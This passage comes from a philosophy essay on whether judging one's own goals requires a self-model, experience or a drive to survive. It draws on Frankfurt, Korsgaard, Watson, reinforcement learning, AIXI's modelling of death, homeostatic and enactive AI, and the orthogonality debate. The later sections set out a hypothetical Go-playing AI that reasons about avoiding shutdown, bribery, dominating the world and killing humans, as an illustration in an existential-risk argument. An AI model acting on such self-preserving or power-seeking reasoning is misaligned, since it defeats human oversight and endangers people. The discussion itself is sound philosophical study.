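How people describe a desire can also change the desire. Taylor imagines a man who can't stop eating cake and feels degraded by it. Someone then persuades him that the real problem is his cholesterol. He still wants to stop eating cake, but according to Taylor this is a different desire, because it no longer involves self-respect. Taylor thinks such descriptions can still be wrong. The man may have been deceiving himself when he thought his dignity was at stake, or he may be deceiving himself now.

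This helps explain how anyone can judge a final goal without using that goal as the standard, which was the difficulty in the coffee robot example. Jean-Paul Sartre thought that people choose their most basic values without reasons. He gave the example of a young man who must either stay with his ailing mother or leave to join the French Resistance. Taylor replies that the young man faces a painful dilemma only because both claims on him already have force. If his choice created them, he could escape the dilemma by declaring one void.

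Taylor himself answers that people who question their most basic values have no fixed standard to judge them by. They go back to a vague sense of what matters and try to put it into better words. The coffee robot's program gives coffee a score of 1, and the robot has no deeper sense of what matters that would make this score wrong.

A strong evaluator therefore needs a picture of the kind of person she is and wants to be, as well as a vocabulary for comparing the worth of her desires. Taylor doesn't require reliable introspection, since he thinks people are most easily deceived about their deepest values. His account comes closer than Frankfurt's to requiring experience, because a vague sense of what matters sounds like something one feels, but he doesn't argue that it has to be felt.

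### Needing a reason to act

Christine Korsgaard tries to explain why a reflective being has to judge its desires. In her account, an animal attends to the world, so when it wants food, it goes after it. A human can also notice that she wants food, and then she has to decide whether the desire is a reason to eat. An observer might see her only act on her strongest desire, but while she is deliberating, she can't just wait to see which desire that is, because she still has to make the decision. She needs a reason, and a desire becomes a reason if she endorses it on reflection.

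Korsgaard therefore thinks that a reflective adult can behave like Frankfurt's wanton but can't be one. If he always does whatever he most wants at the moment, he is treating the strength of a desire as a reason, which is already a principle.

Reflection can also be hard to stop. Korsgaard describes a lawyer whose rich client has died and left his money to medical research. The lawyer then finds a later will that leaves everything to a nephew who will spend it on beer and comic books. She could easily suppress the later will. She knows she would disapprove of herself, but she believes people disapprove of such acts only because they usually do harm, and this one would do good. So she considers ignoring her disapproval and doing whatever is most useful, but then she can also ask why she should do what is most useful.

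According to Korsgaard, this questioning ends with a *practical identity*, a description under which someone values herself and finds her life worth living. She might value herself as a mother, a citizen or a member of a religion. If the lawyer values herself as a lawyer, the thought that lawyers don't suppress wills may settle the matter.

The lawyer could still ask why she should value being a lawyer. Korsgaard answers that beneath these identities is a more basic one, our identity as beings who need some practical identity to act at all. She calls this our humanity and argues that anyone who acts for reasons has to value it.

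Nozick criticized Rand for a similar step, inferring that something is valuable because having values requires it. Korsgaard has a better defence than Rand, because her argument is about what a person commits herself to by deliberating. The lawyer can't consistently treat something as a reason while dismissing whatever makes it one. But even if she can't help valuing her humanity, it may not follow that her humanity is valuable, just as someone who can't help trusting his memory may still have a bad one.

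Korsgaard explicitly rejects the idea that people have certain knowledge of their own minds, so her argument doesn't need infallible introspection. It does require the agent to be aware of a desire as hers and to think of herself as someone who does certain things and refuses to do others. A robot's self-model might contain the entry "kitchen robot", but that entry would begin to resemble a practical identity only if the robot used it to decide which of its own goals to act on.

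### What stops the regress

The lawyer's endless questioning is also a problem for Frankfurt. Watson asked whether someone could be a wanton about their second-order volitions. The unwilling addict wants his wish to stay off the drug to win, but that is just another desire. Suppose he also admires dissolute poets and, for that reason, wants his craving to win. His second-order desires then conflict, and it isn't clear which of them represents his own standpoint. Adding a third-order desire doesn't settle this, because third-order desires can conflict in the same way.

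Frankfurt anticipated this danger in his 1971 paper and replied that people can end the series of higher-order desires by identifying decisively with a desire. Someone who wholeheartedly wants to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work has no further question to answer. Watson thought this reply was either arbitrary or undermined Frankfurt's account. If "decisively" only means that the person refuses to go any higher, it doesn't explain why he is entitled to stop. If his commitment makes the desire his own, the hierarchy of desires doesn't explain why it is his.

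Frankfurt's later lectures suggest a better reply. In them, he describes identifying with one's desires as the default. People usually go along with what they want without noticing, and a problem arises only when something in them resists, as in the example of the son. This stops the regress because going along with a desire doesn't require a further desire to go along with it.

But someone who has never questioned any of his desires then looks just like a wanton. Frankfurt could say that he differs from a wanton because he would have objected if something had seemed wrong. On this reading, a desire is someone's own if they can disown it but don't. The coffee robot never objects to its goal, but we can't infer from this that it accepts the goal, because it has no way to object.

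Watson also raised the problem of brainwashing. In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, the state conditions people from birth to like the lives it has planned for them. They might well have the desires they want to have, yet many readers would hesitate to call them free. Frankfurt later answered that people make an attitude their own by taking responsibility for it, however they came to have it. On his account, if engineers trained a robot to want coffee, examine that desire and approve of it, the fact that they had put the goal there would not by itself stop it from being the robot's own. People who find this hard to accept need to explain how an ordinary upbringing differs, since nobody chooses their first values.

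### Judging what to do without judging oneself

Watson had a more basic objection to Frankfurt's view in *Free Agency* (1975). He thought that people making practical judgments usually ask what is worth doing, not which of their desires should win. Someone deciding whether to visit a sick friend thinks about the friend, and may even decide that the visit is worthwhile before she has any desire to make it. Afterwards she may want her new desire to go to win out over her laziness, but that second-order volition is a result of her judgment, not its source.

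Watson thinks that valuing something means more than being moved towards it. A woman with a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby in the bath sees nothing good about doing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent's face with the racquet without thinking that this would be even slightly good. Watson takes people's values to be, roughly, the principles and ends that they would describe, in a cool and honest moment, as making up a good and defensible life.

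If Watson is right, a being can judge what is worth doing without thinking about itself. A robot with enough knowledge of people and some standard besides getting coffee might conclude that fetching coffee is a waste of time. But like John Perry in the supermarket, who didn't realize that the mess was his, it could believe this and go on fetching coffee because it hadn't connected the belief with its own goal. To judge its own goal, it would have to represent that goal as its own. Watson's objection therefore shows that a lot of evaluation can do without a self-model, but not that reflective evaluation can.

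Watson's account also suggests that a self-model is not enough. He argues that valuing and desiring can conflict because they come from independent sources of motivation. People have appetites and passions, but they also make judgments about what is good. According to Watson, animals are moved only by appetite and perhaps passion, while God, as traditionally conceived, would be moved only by his own judgment. The coffee robot has only its score for coffee, so even if engineers gave it a perfect readout of its own goal, it would have no other standard by which to find that goal silly.

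Even a being with many values could not judge them all at once. Watson argues that people can reject some of their ends and principles only from the standpoint of others they keep, so someone who gave up all of them would have no standpoint left.

### People who care without much reflection

Some people with little grasp of themselves still seem to value things. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that people with dementia eventually lose the capacity for *critical interests*, which are interests in making one's life as a whole a good one. He concluded that others should follow the wishes these patients expressed before they became ill. Jaworska's *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999) disputes that people with dementia can no longer form critical interests.

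She argues that valuing doesn't require a view of one's whole life. According to *Who decides now?* (2025), an article in the student newspaper The Justice, she defines the ability to value as the ability to care about something in a lasting and meaningful way, and presents evidence that people with dementia can keep old values and form new ones. For example, a woman who doesn't know what year it is might be upset whenever the staff stop her from laying the table, because being useful matters to her. Similarly, Hirsch (2023) argues that some patients in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease and some young children can express what is important to them in ways that go beyond mere desire.

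The dementia cases are a problem for Dworkin, but Frankfurt and Korsgaard can probably accept them. Neither says a person needs to remember her life story to reflect. A patient might lose her temper and be ashamed of it a moment later, even though she can't remember her wedding. She might also still value herself as a helpful person, which would be a practical identity.

Young children are a harder case for Frankfurt, who classed very young ones as wantons. In the lectures, he also claimed that stepping back from oneself is what makes it possible to care about things rather than just want them. Imagine a three-year-old who looks after a sick rabbit and cries when it gets worse. She seems to care about the rabbit, although she has probably never considered whether her wish to look after it is a good one. Frankfurt could reply that she reflects in some way that is hard to notice, but then almost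 any lasting attachment might count as reflection. It seems more likely that he was wrong about caring. This doesn't affect his view of reflective evaluation, because the girl can care about the rabbit without asking whether it is worth caring about.

### A robot that discovers its own goals

Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015), in *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own*, apply a similar idea to machines. They say an event has *first-person meaning* when it is important to the system itself and not just to an observer. They argue that this requires the system to see itself as having goals and to recognize how the event relates to them, given what it can do and what its surroundings allow.

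They describe an imaginary robot in a car factory that welds panels to doors and then fits the doors to cars. At first it only follows its program, with no representation of any goal. It then begins to observe itself. Its sensors record its actions and what is true at each moment, and from these records it learns what each action requires and changes. It also learns that it has to weld the panel before fitting the door, because it can't reach the panel afterwards. Finally, it works out that its behaviour makes sense if it is trying to produce cars with welded and fitted doors, and it records this as its goal.

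The robot can now explain its actions to itself. Picking up the torch was important because it made the welding possible. A broken welding station is bad because it keeps the robot from reaching its goal, while damage to the car's engine doesn't matter to it. The researchers implemented and demonstrated the learning method in software. They also built an agent that adopted the goals it had discovered and used a planning algorithm to change its behaviour accordingly.

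Botelho and colleagues use this proposal to answer the enactivists, who hold that sugar means something to a bacterium because of the bacterium's metabolism. They reply that the bacterium follows physical laws just as a program follows instructions, so the meaning is only in the mind of the observer. They argue that meaning depends on whether a system interprets itself as having goals, which a program could in principle do.

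John Searle argued that following formal rules can never produce understanding, so he would say that this self-interpretation is just more rule-following. The researchers answer that human minds also arise from mechanisms that follow rules. If so, a system that follows rules could still have first-person meaning, but this doesn't show that recording a goal in a database is enough to produce it.

Whether an unconscious self-model would satisfy the researchers' condition depends on their distinction between cold and phenomenal awareness. *Cold* awareness is the information a conscious being has when it is aware of something, without the accompanying sensations, and *phenomenal* awareness is the sensations. A parent who is aware that her children are in the room knows they are there and also feels something. An unconscious self-model is enough for cold first-person meanings, which are all the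 researchers claim to have produced. They accept that the full problem involves phenomenal awareness and leave it for later work.

The cold version could help a robot handle cases that nobody had written instructions for. A robot that represents a broken welding station as an obstacle to its own goal could look for another station or call for a repair. But "concerns" is too strong a word for this, because nothing in the method gives the robot the sense of loss that Todd May associates with caring.

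The robot also learns about its goal by watching its own behaviour, so it is not introspecting, and it might get the goal wrong. If Binswanger's stone-gathering robot used this method, it would need some way to tell that the footprints were only a side effect.

More importantly, the welding robot never judges its goal. It can tell that a broken station is bad for welding, but it cannot judge whether welding is worth doing. Even the agent that adopts the goals it discovers never considers reasons against them. Seeing a goal as one's own makes it possible to judge whether the goal is worth having, but a system can see a goal as its own without ever judging it.

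### Experience and survival

Reflective evaluation therefore requires a self-model that represents the goal as the system's own, and some other standard to judge it by. It may not require experience. Frankfurt and Korsgaard both describe reflection as happening in a conscious mind, but the steps they describe are representing a desire, treating it as open to question, and accepting or rejecting it. None of these is obviously impossible without experience.

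One could argue that an unconscious system only appears to judge, because judging requires understanding and understanding requires consciousness. That may be true, but the argument would apply to any judgment, even the judgment that it is raining, and not specifically to judging one's own goals.

None of these accounts implies that a reflective being has a drive to survive. Frankfurt's insect tries to stay alive without reflecting, and reflecting doesn't by itself make anyone want to live. Reflection can lead someone either to protect a goal or to want to be rid of it. The willing addict would fight to keep his craving, while the unwilling addict would be glad to lose his. Korsgaard connects the strictest obligations with cases where a person would rather die than betray who she is. For example, someone who values herself as a loyal friend may judge that she should stay loyal even if it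 kills her.

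## The view that evaluation needs neither

A satnav ranks routes by travel time. When the driver misses a turn, it finds another route to the same address, but it does not evaluate whether the address is worth visiting. *Agency from a causal perspective* gives navigation systems and content recommenders as examples of systems that are somewhat goal-directed but have no drive to preserve themselves.

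On the functional view of value, the satnav is already evaluating, because to value something is to rank outcomes and act on the ranking. A restaurant guide doesn't meet this definition because it doesn't act on its rankings, and neither does a river, because it reaches the sea without comparing destinations. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, similarly describe a motivated system as one that sorts what it perceives into better and worse with regard to a goal, and moves towards the better. They argue that a program that only predicts symbols can't do this, because the patterns among symbols don't make any symbol better than another, so the ordering has to come from something outside the symbols. But the system doesn't have to care about anything. In their view, an uncaring algorithm that only follows instructions could be intelligent if it achieved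 its goals effectively.

### Values in a corridor

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and error, gives this view a mathematical form. A *reward function* assigns a number to what happens at each step. A *value function* assigns each state the total reward that the system can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

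Here s is the current state, r₀ is the reward at this step, and r₁ is the reward at the next. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. E is the average over possible futures, given how the system behaves.

Suppose the coffee robot is in a corridor with three squares, A, B and C, and a cup of coffee on C. The robot gets a reward of 1 for picking up the cup, which ends the task, and 0 for everything else. If the discount factor is 0.9, C is worth 1, B is worth 0.9 because the reward is one step away, and A is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Now suppose there is a biscuit worth 0.5 one step from A in the other direction, and the robot can have only one of the two. From A, the biscuit is worth 0.45, so the robot goes for the coffee.

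The robot can learn these numbers. The philosopher Patrick Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, describes a common method called Q-learning, in which a system keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow from taking action a in state s. After each step, it moves that estimate in the direction of the error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward the robot has just received, and Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new state. Suppose all the estimates start at 0 and the robot corrects each error in full. On its first trip, only picking up the cup produces an error, and the estimate for that action rises to 1. On the second trip, walking from B to C leads to a state where the best action is worth 1, so the estimate for that step rises to 0.9. On the third trip, the estimate for the step from A to B rises to 0.81. The robot now favours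 these two steps because they lead to the cup, even though neither brings a reward itself.

None of these terms refers to the robot as itself. The state includes the robot being on A and the cup being on C, and the formula treats both facts the same way. The formula also has no term for the robot's continued existence. If the owner planned to scrap the robot as soon as it picked up the cup, C would still be worth 1.

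The robot's numbers do much of what first-order evaluation does for people, although calling a number "value" doesn't make it one. With them, the robot can pass up a small reward for a larger one that takes longer to reach, and change its plans when someone moves the cup.

### An agent outside its own world

Unlike the robot in the corridor, AIXI, an idealised agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, does not appear in its own model of the world. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It doesn't know what world it is in, so it considers every program that could be generating these observations and rewards. It gives shorter programs more weight at first, then shifts weight towards those that predict its experience well. It chooses the action with the highest expected total reward.

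These programs take in AIXI's actions and send back observations and rewards. AIXI's own calculation happens outside all of them. No computer could carry out that calculation exactly, so nobody could build AIXI, and no program on its list could contain a complete copy of it. AIXI is still a useful test case because it ranks its options as well as its information allows and has no self-model.

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) argue that AIXI takes its own death into account. In AIXI's model, the probabilities of everything it might observe next can add up to less than 1. For example, the model might give one observation a probability of 0.7 and another 0.2, and allow no others. The researchers interpret the missing 0.1 as the probability that AIXI dies and observes nothing more. Since it would also receive no more rewards, death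 adds 0 to its total reward.

They then proved that subtracting a constant from every reward can make AIμ, a relative of AIXI that knows its true environment from the start, choose death. If AIμ expects a reward of 0.6 at every step for as long as it lives, with a discount factor of 0.9, staying alive is worth 0.6 + 0.54 + 0.486 + ... = 6. Jumping off a cliff is worth 0, so AIμ stays away from the edge. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward, each step brings −0.4 and staying alive is worth −4. AIμ then jumps, because jumping is still worth 0.

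In the standard setting, where the probabilities add up to 1, subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't change what an agent does. The subtraction matters here because a dead agent receives no reward to subtract from. If the designers had instead modelled death as a state with a reward of 0 for ever, subtracting 1 would have made each of those rewards −1. Death would then be worth −10, and AIμ would stay alive.

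Both versions of AIμ agree about which lives are better, but one avoids death and the other seeks it. This is strong evidence that evaluation doesn't require self-preservation, at least in the first-order sense. Martin and colleagues also note that an agent can reason effectively about death without explicitly representing it. They warn that agents people could actually build may behave differently, and their proofs cover only actions that lead to certain and immediate death.

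AIXI has to learn how dangerous its world is, but it can learn only from actions it survives. Suppose it starts out thinking that a button is equally likely to be harmless or to have a 50% chance of killing it on each press. If it presses the button ten times and survives, it will consider the harmless version 1,024 times as likely, because it had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving the deadly one. This inference is sensible, but if it is wrong, AIXI can never correct it, because only AIXI's own death would be evidence for the deadly version. AIXI may go on believing that a deadly action, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it if it never tries that action.

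### When a machine has goals

A machine that can rank states may still not have goals of its own. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, notes that AI researchers often describe agents without presupposing subjectivity or robust moral responsibility, which is in tension with how philosophers use the word "agent". Butlin looks for the minimum a system needs to be an agent, and leaves out emotion and reflection on one's own motives because neither seems essential.

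He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory that an agent must learn to respond to particular features of its surroundings. For example, a bird might peck at pellets of various colours and find that the red ones taste good. It then learns to eat when its visual system is in the state that goes with red pellets. According to Dretske, the bird now eats because it "thinks" there is a red pellet in front of it.

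Butlin objects that this theory would count AlexNet, a 2012 program that labels photographs, as an agent. During training, AlexNet received a picture and the correct label, and an algorithm adjusted the program to make that label more likely next time. AlexNet learned to answer "panda" when it was in the internal state that goes with pictures of pandas, just as the bird learned to eat red pellets. But AlexNet doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. Its answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, so it can't give an answer for the sake of what will follow.

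Butlin contrasts AlexNet with DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games. DQN was given the screen and the score, but not the right moves. A move that earned no points might be needed to reach a part of the game where it could earn many, so DQN had to learn which moves would lead to points later. Butlin concludes that a system is an agent if and only if it produces some of its outputs through learning how its outputs affect its later inputs and using this to do well over a series of steps.

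This definition requires learning, but not self-awareness or self-preservation. If engineers gave the coffee robot a complete map and a program for finding the best route, it would plan well but would not be an agent. Butlin also says that a program trained to copy DQN's moves would not be an agent, even if it played identically. DQN makes a move because such moves led to points, whereas the copy makes it because the move was in its training examples. The two systems do act for different reasons, but it would matter little to someone in the coffee robot's way whether the robot had learned its route or an engineer had programmed it.

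The philosopher Leonard Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, sets weaker requirements for the most minimal kind of goal. He says a system has such a goal if it keeps seeking some state in many different situations and attributing the goal to it helps people predict, understand or control what it does. A chess program qualifies because saying that it "wants to capture the queen" can help people predict its moves. A pocket calculator doesn't qualify because it doesn't keep seeking any state.

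Dung then describes agency along five dimensions, of which goal-directedness is the most basic:

- *Goal-directedness* is higher when a system represents how good an outcome is separately from how to bring it about.
- *Autonomy* is the ability to act without someone prompting each action, and is higher in systems that rely more on learning and less on what their designers built in.
- *Efficacy* is the ability to affect the world without someone else's help. A person with locked-in syndrome has little efficacy but can score highly on everything else.
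- *Planning* is greater in systems that can look further ahead, and requires the kind of learning that Butlin describes.
- *Intentionality* is acting for reasons. Dung proposes that having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons, and then endorse or revise them, is enough for it.

Researchers can test for the higher form of goal-directedness in animals. They teach a rat to press a lever for food, then make the rat averse to that food while it is away from the lever. A rat that represents the food as the outcome of pressing will press less when it next sees the lever, but a rat acting from habit will keep pressing for a while because it has learned only that pressing is good.

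*Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) also suggests thinking of agency in several dimensions instead of looking for one definition. Reflection can then matter to agency without being essential to it. A chess program and a philosopher can both have goals, but only the philosopher can question hers. Dung's dimensions don't presuppose consciousness, although he leaves open whether some forms of agency require it in practice.

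Dung and Butlin disagree about language models trained only to predict text. Dung thinks the best way to predict a sufficiently complex one is to attribute to it the goal of predicting text accurately. Butlin says that such a model is not an agent, because its predictions didn't affect what it saw next during training. Developers now also train language models by reinforcement on multi-step tasks, where a model's early actions affect what it faces later. By Butlin's test, that training can produce agents.

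### Goals that someone else chose

Many philosophers would reply that these systems only pursue goals that people assigned to them. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) argues that current AI systems lack genuine agency partly because they operate within rigid, pre-programmed objectives. This resembles Jonas's distinction between having a purpose and serving one.

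*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026) separates two questions that the objection combines, whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour and whether the standard it uses comes from the system itself. For AlexNet, the answer to both is no, because it can't check an answer until someone supplies the label. A thermostat can measure how far the room is from the target temperature, but someone else chose the target. A reinforcement learner can evaluate a whole course of action by its results, but its designers wrote the reward function.

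The usual reply is that evolution assigned people their goals too. Butlin's account supports part of this. He argues that learning can create standards much as natural selection gives hearts the function of pumping, because both preserve whatever had the right effects. If he is right, a move that loses points is a mistake by a standard that comes from DQN's own learning history.

It can't be enough for having a function that something persists because of its effects. Butlin mentions a leak in a gas hose that persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, but poisoning people is not what the leak is *for*. He cites a proposal by the philosopher Nicholas Shea that specifically names natural selection and learning from feedback as sources of functions. This correctly excludes the leak, but it doesn't fully explain why these processes create standards and others don't.

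Whether an engineer intended a robot to have a goal doesn't seem to settle whether the goal is the robot's own. Critics can also object that a robot that fetches coffee is carrying out somebody's plan, while a person who likes sugar isn't, because evolution had no intentions. But if a breeder had deliberately produced someone's sweet tooth by arranging her grandparents' marriage, she would still like sugar. Dung's account requires that a theory of agency not rule out a system just because of its origin, whether in evolution or in design.

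A better version of the objection is about what a system can do with the goals it has been given. Evolution gave people many conflicting desires, along with the ability to learn, argue and change their minds. It favoured sexual desire because sex led to children, but people can use contraception without feeling that anything has gone wrong. On this version, the coffee robot's goal is less its own because the robot can't revise it, not because an engineer chose it. Dung's dimension of autonomy makes this a matter of degree, and he counts cats as highly autonomous because they acquire new preferences during their lives.

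Engineers choose a learning system's reward, but that doesn't fully determine its goals. The system may learn to pursue something that coincided with the reward during training. If the coffee is always at the right-hand end of the corridor during training, a robot rewarded for reaching it could learn to go right, and keep going right after someone moves the coffee to the left.

### Machines with needs

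Some researchers have tried to meet the objection by giving machines needs. In *homeostatic reinforcement learning*, which Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed in 2014 as a theory of how animals learn, reward depends on the state of the learner's body. Bodies keep their temperature, blood sugar and so on close to certain levels, called set points. In the simplest case, with only one need, reward is the amount by which an action reduces the distance from the set point:

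reward = |set point − level before| − |set point − level after|

Suppose a robot's energy has a set point of 10 and a portion of food adds 3. If the robot eats at level 6, it goes to 9. Its distance from the set point falls from 4 to 1, so it gets a reward of 3. If it eats at level 8, it goes to 11 and gets a reward of only 1. If it eats at level 10, it goes to 13 and gets a reward of −3. The coffee in the corridor was always worth 1, but the value of food depends on how hungry the robot is.

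The robot can't increase its total reward by letting itself get hungry before eating. If its energy falls from 10 to 7, it loses 3, and when it eats at the next step it gets 3 back. With a discount factor of 0.9, the meal counts for only 2.7, so the robot ends up 0.3 worse off. Without discounting, the total reward would depend only on the robot's distance from the set point at the start and the end, so starving for a week before eating would score as well as eating at once. Keramati and Gutkin proved that, with discounting, an agent that maximizes its reward also minimizes its discounted distance from the set point.

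This reward refers to the system's own body, but a fuel gauge is enough to calculate it. Martin and colleagues' result implies that it doesn't create a survival drive either. A robot at its set point has no reward left to gain, and each time its energy falls and it recharges, it loses a little reward overall. If being switched off counts as a reward of 0, a robot at its set point that expects its energy to fall again would do slightly better by switching itself off. To prevent this, designers would have to count shutdown as something bad, for example by treating it as an energy level of 0.

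The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed in 2019 that machines should have bodies that can be harmed. They suggested using soft materials full of sensors, so that a robot could detect stretching, pressure and damage throughout its body and act to keep itself in good condition. They thought such a machine might acquire something like feelings, which would give it its own motivation and a way to evaluate what it does. They didn't claim that it would have inner experience like a person's, and they expected it to behave more intelligently even if it only acted as if it had feelings.

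In reply to Damasio's earlier work, Ma and Narayanan argue that survival is just a difficult goal that takes a long time to pursue in a changing environment. They think another goal could serve the same purpose if it were hard enough, and imagine a program with no body that has to earn a certain amount of money online by a deadline. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that intelligence requires a body at risk. But it doesn't address whether anything matters to the program, which could miss its deadline without losing anything of its own.

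### Whether the norms are the machine's own

Enactivists think a robot with a fuel gauge still has the wrong kind of need. In *The Problem of Meaning*, Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) want machines that are the source of their own values. Following earlier enactive work, they say such a machine must be self-producing, precarious and adaptive, like a living cell. They acknowledge that engineers have struggled to build machines that physically produce themselves. Some researchers therefore try to give robots self-sustaining habits instead. These habits could supply standards, much as Barandiaran and Rama propose for people.

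Kiverstein and colleagues propose to model this using the *free energy principle*, a mathematical theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. It describes living things as acting to stay in the states that are normal for them, such as being in water for a fish. Free energy is roughly a measure of the mismatch between what a system expects to sense and what it senses. The theory is so general that it also applies to two pendulums hanging from the same beam that come to swing together. The researchers therefore single out systems that choose between courses of action by comparing how much free energy they expect from each.

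Kiverstein and colleagues' main example is a simulated bacterium by Tschantz and colleagues. It can run forwards, which is useful when it expects to reach more food, or tumble to face a new direction, which is useful when it needs to learn more about its surroundings. The simulation selects the action with the greater expected reduction in free energy, and it reproduces at least some of the food-seeking of real bacteria. Kiverstein and colleagues suggest that reducing expected free energy could serve as a norm that belongs to the machine itself.

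They are hopeful about this approach but end with doubts that they think need more work. A model of autonomy may not be autonomous, just as a model of intelligence may not be intelligent. The simulated bacterium exchanges no matter or energy with its surroundings and does nothing to produce itself. They also cite Shigeru Taguchi and Froese, one of the three authors, who argue that a simulated agent may act as if it had its own norms, but that its existence does not result from anything it does.

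How serious these doubts are depends on what kind of thing valuing is. A simulated calculator really adds, but a simulated stomach doesn't digest food. On the functional view, valuing is like adding, so a simulation that ranks options and acts on the ranking is really evaluating. The enactive view holds that valuing is more like digestion, and that a simulation leaves out something essential to it.

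In *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, Guckelsberger and Salge look for a value function that comes from the agent's own situation. They propose *empowerment*, which measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it will later sense. A robot in an open room has more empowerment than one stuck in a corner, and a robot that has stopped working has none. An agent that maximizes empowerment would therefore have a reason to keep itself working without a separate reward for survival. They argue that if the agent's existence is precarious, features of the world become relevant to its identity. But a designer still has to decide that the agent should maximize empowerment.

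Rafiee and Sutton welcome enactive ideas and think reinforcement learning already captures some of them. They also discuss methods that move the standard further inside the system, such as rewarding it for getting better at predicting its surroundings. But they conclude that no system yet has norms that arise from its own organization. They point out that designers of control systems specify the set point from outside, and the same is true of the homeostatic robot's set point of 10.

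An enactivist can't object merely that a robot's target came from outside, because evolution set human body temperature at about 37 degrees. But if someone reset a person's temperature to 45 degrees, she would die, so a set point can be wrong for her even if her body keeps to it. If someone changed a simulated robot's energy target from 10 to 20, the robot would pursue 20, and nothing about the robot would make that a mistake. A physical robot that runs on its battery is in between. A target of 0 would leave it unable to move, so its energy target can be wrong for it in at least this limited way, although it doesn't build or repair itself. Rafiee and Sutton leave open what self-maintenance should mean for a machine, and suggest that it might concern the machine's battery, hardware or learned skills.

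## Whether a system that reflects on its goals would change them

Suppose engineers gave the coffee robot a self-model that represents fetching coffee as its own goal, and the ability to ask whether that goal is worth having. The robot might decide that fetching coffee is a silly goal, or it might see no reason to change. Some philosophers think that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to question a silly goal. If they are right, the best-known argument for taking the threat seriously has a gap.

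### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct that argument from two premises. The first is that AI systems far more intelligent than people are a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Together they seem to imply that an uncontrollable machine might have a goal whose pursuit kills everyone.

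Müller and Cannon accept both premises but think "intelligence" means something different in each. In the premise about control, it means *general intelligence*, the kind people have, but more of it. Bostrom, for example, defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. In the orthogonality thesis, it means *instrumental intelligence*, the skill of finding means to a given end. If so, the conclusion doesn't follow, just as the reassuring argument fails when "values" changes its meaning. General intelligence may well include instrumental intelligence, but then the orthogonality thesis covers only that part of it.

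They argue that using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout doesn't help. If both premises are about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis looks doubtful. People reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to wonder why, so an intellect that surpasses people in nearly every domain should be able to wonder too.

If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the premise about control looks doubtful. AlphaGo is already superhuman at its goal of winning the board game Go, yet it threatens nobody because it deals with nothing outside the game. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro imagined a chess computer that is told to maximize its performance and works out that it would do better with more computing power, a secure electricity supply and its own survival. Müller and Cannon compare a machine that considers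 only its assigned task to a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order. Omohundro's computer is more like a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They see no reason why a machine that can think beyond its task in this way would stop short of examining its own goal.

The comparison doesn't quite support them, though. A general who gives up a battle to win the war is still judging a means to her goal, and she can do that brilliantly without asking whether the war is worth winning.

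### What a Go machine could think

Müller and Cannon make their challenge concrete with an imaginary AlphaGo+++, which has superhuman instrumental intelligence and wants to win at Go. They list thoughts that people who warn about AI seem to allow it:

- It can win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent.
- It cannot win if it is turned off.
- The more it dominates the world, the better its chances.
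- It should kill all humans, because that would improve its chances of winning.

A longer list contains thoughts that the machine supposedly can't have, such as that winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery, that it is responsible for its actions, that dominating the world may involve suffering and violate rights, that some goals are better than others, and that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think the line between the lists is arbitrary. They ask why a machine that can see that it won't win if someone turns it off can't also see that some things matter more than Go.

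They are right about part of the list. A machine that planned to dominate the world would have to know that domination makes people suffer and violates what they regard as their rights, because it would have to predict how they would fight back. Anyone who fears such a machine should accept that it could have that thought. The thought about the off switch is also a prediction, which any plan for winning has to take into account. But to judge how important Go is, the machine has to compare it with other things, and it needs some standard for the comparison.

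After publishing the paper, the two philosophers invited criticism on an online forum, and one reader replied with a story about a man who learns that everyone he loves is locked in a secret prison and that the people around him are unconscious simulations. The prisoners will go free if white wins a certain game of Go, but will be tortured for ever if black wins. The man would happily bribe whoever is playing black to lose. He understands what honour and promises are, but they don't matter to him compared with the game. If someone told him that some things are more important than Go, he would ask what could possibly be more important than this game.

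The man's single-mindedness makes sense only because he loves the prisoners, and the Go machine loves nobody. But the reader argued that a machine wouldn't need a story like this. Its designers could build it to care only about Go, and it could still answer questions about suffering correctly.

### Judging a new goal by the old one

The mathematician Olle Häggström wrote a detailed reply to the paper. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, takes up four ways in which an intelligent system might fail to change its goals, all of which the two philosophers had found implausible:

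1. *It is unable to reflect on its goals.* Häggström rules this out for a superintelligence, which by definition can do whatever people can do.
2. *It is able to reflect but doesn't.* He leaves this open. The machine would certainly think about its instrumental goals, because choosing good ones is a large part of being intelligent. People seem to step back and consider their lives more than other animals do, which might suggest that a superintelligence would do so even more, but he calls this a wild extrapolation and thinks the answer may depend on the machine's design.
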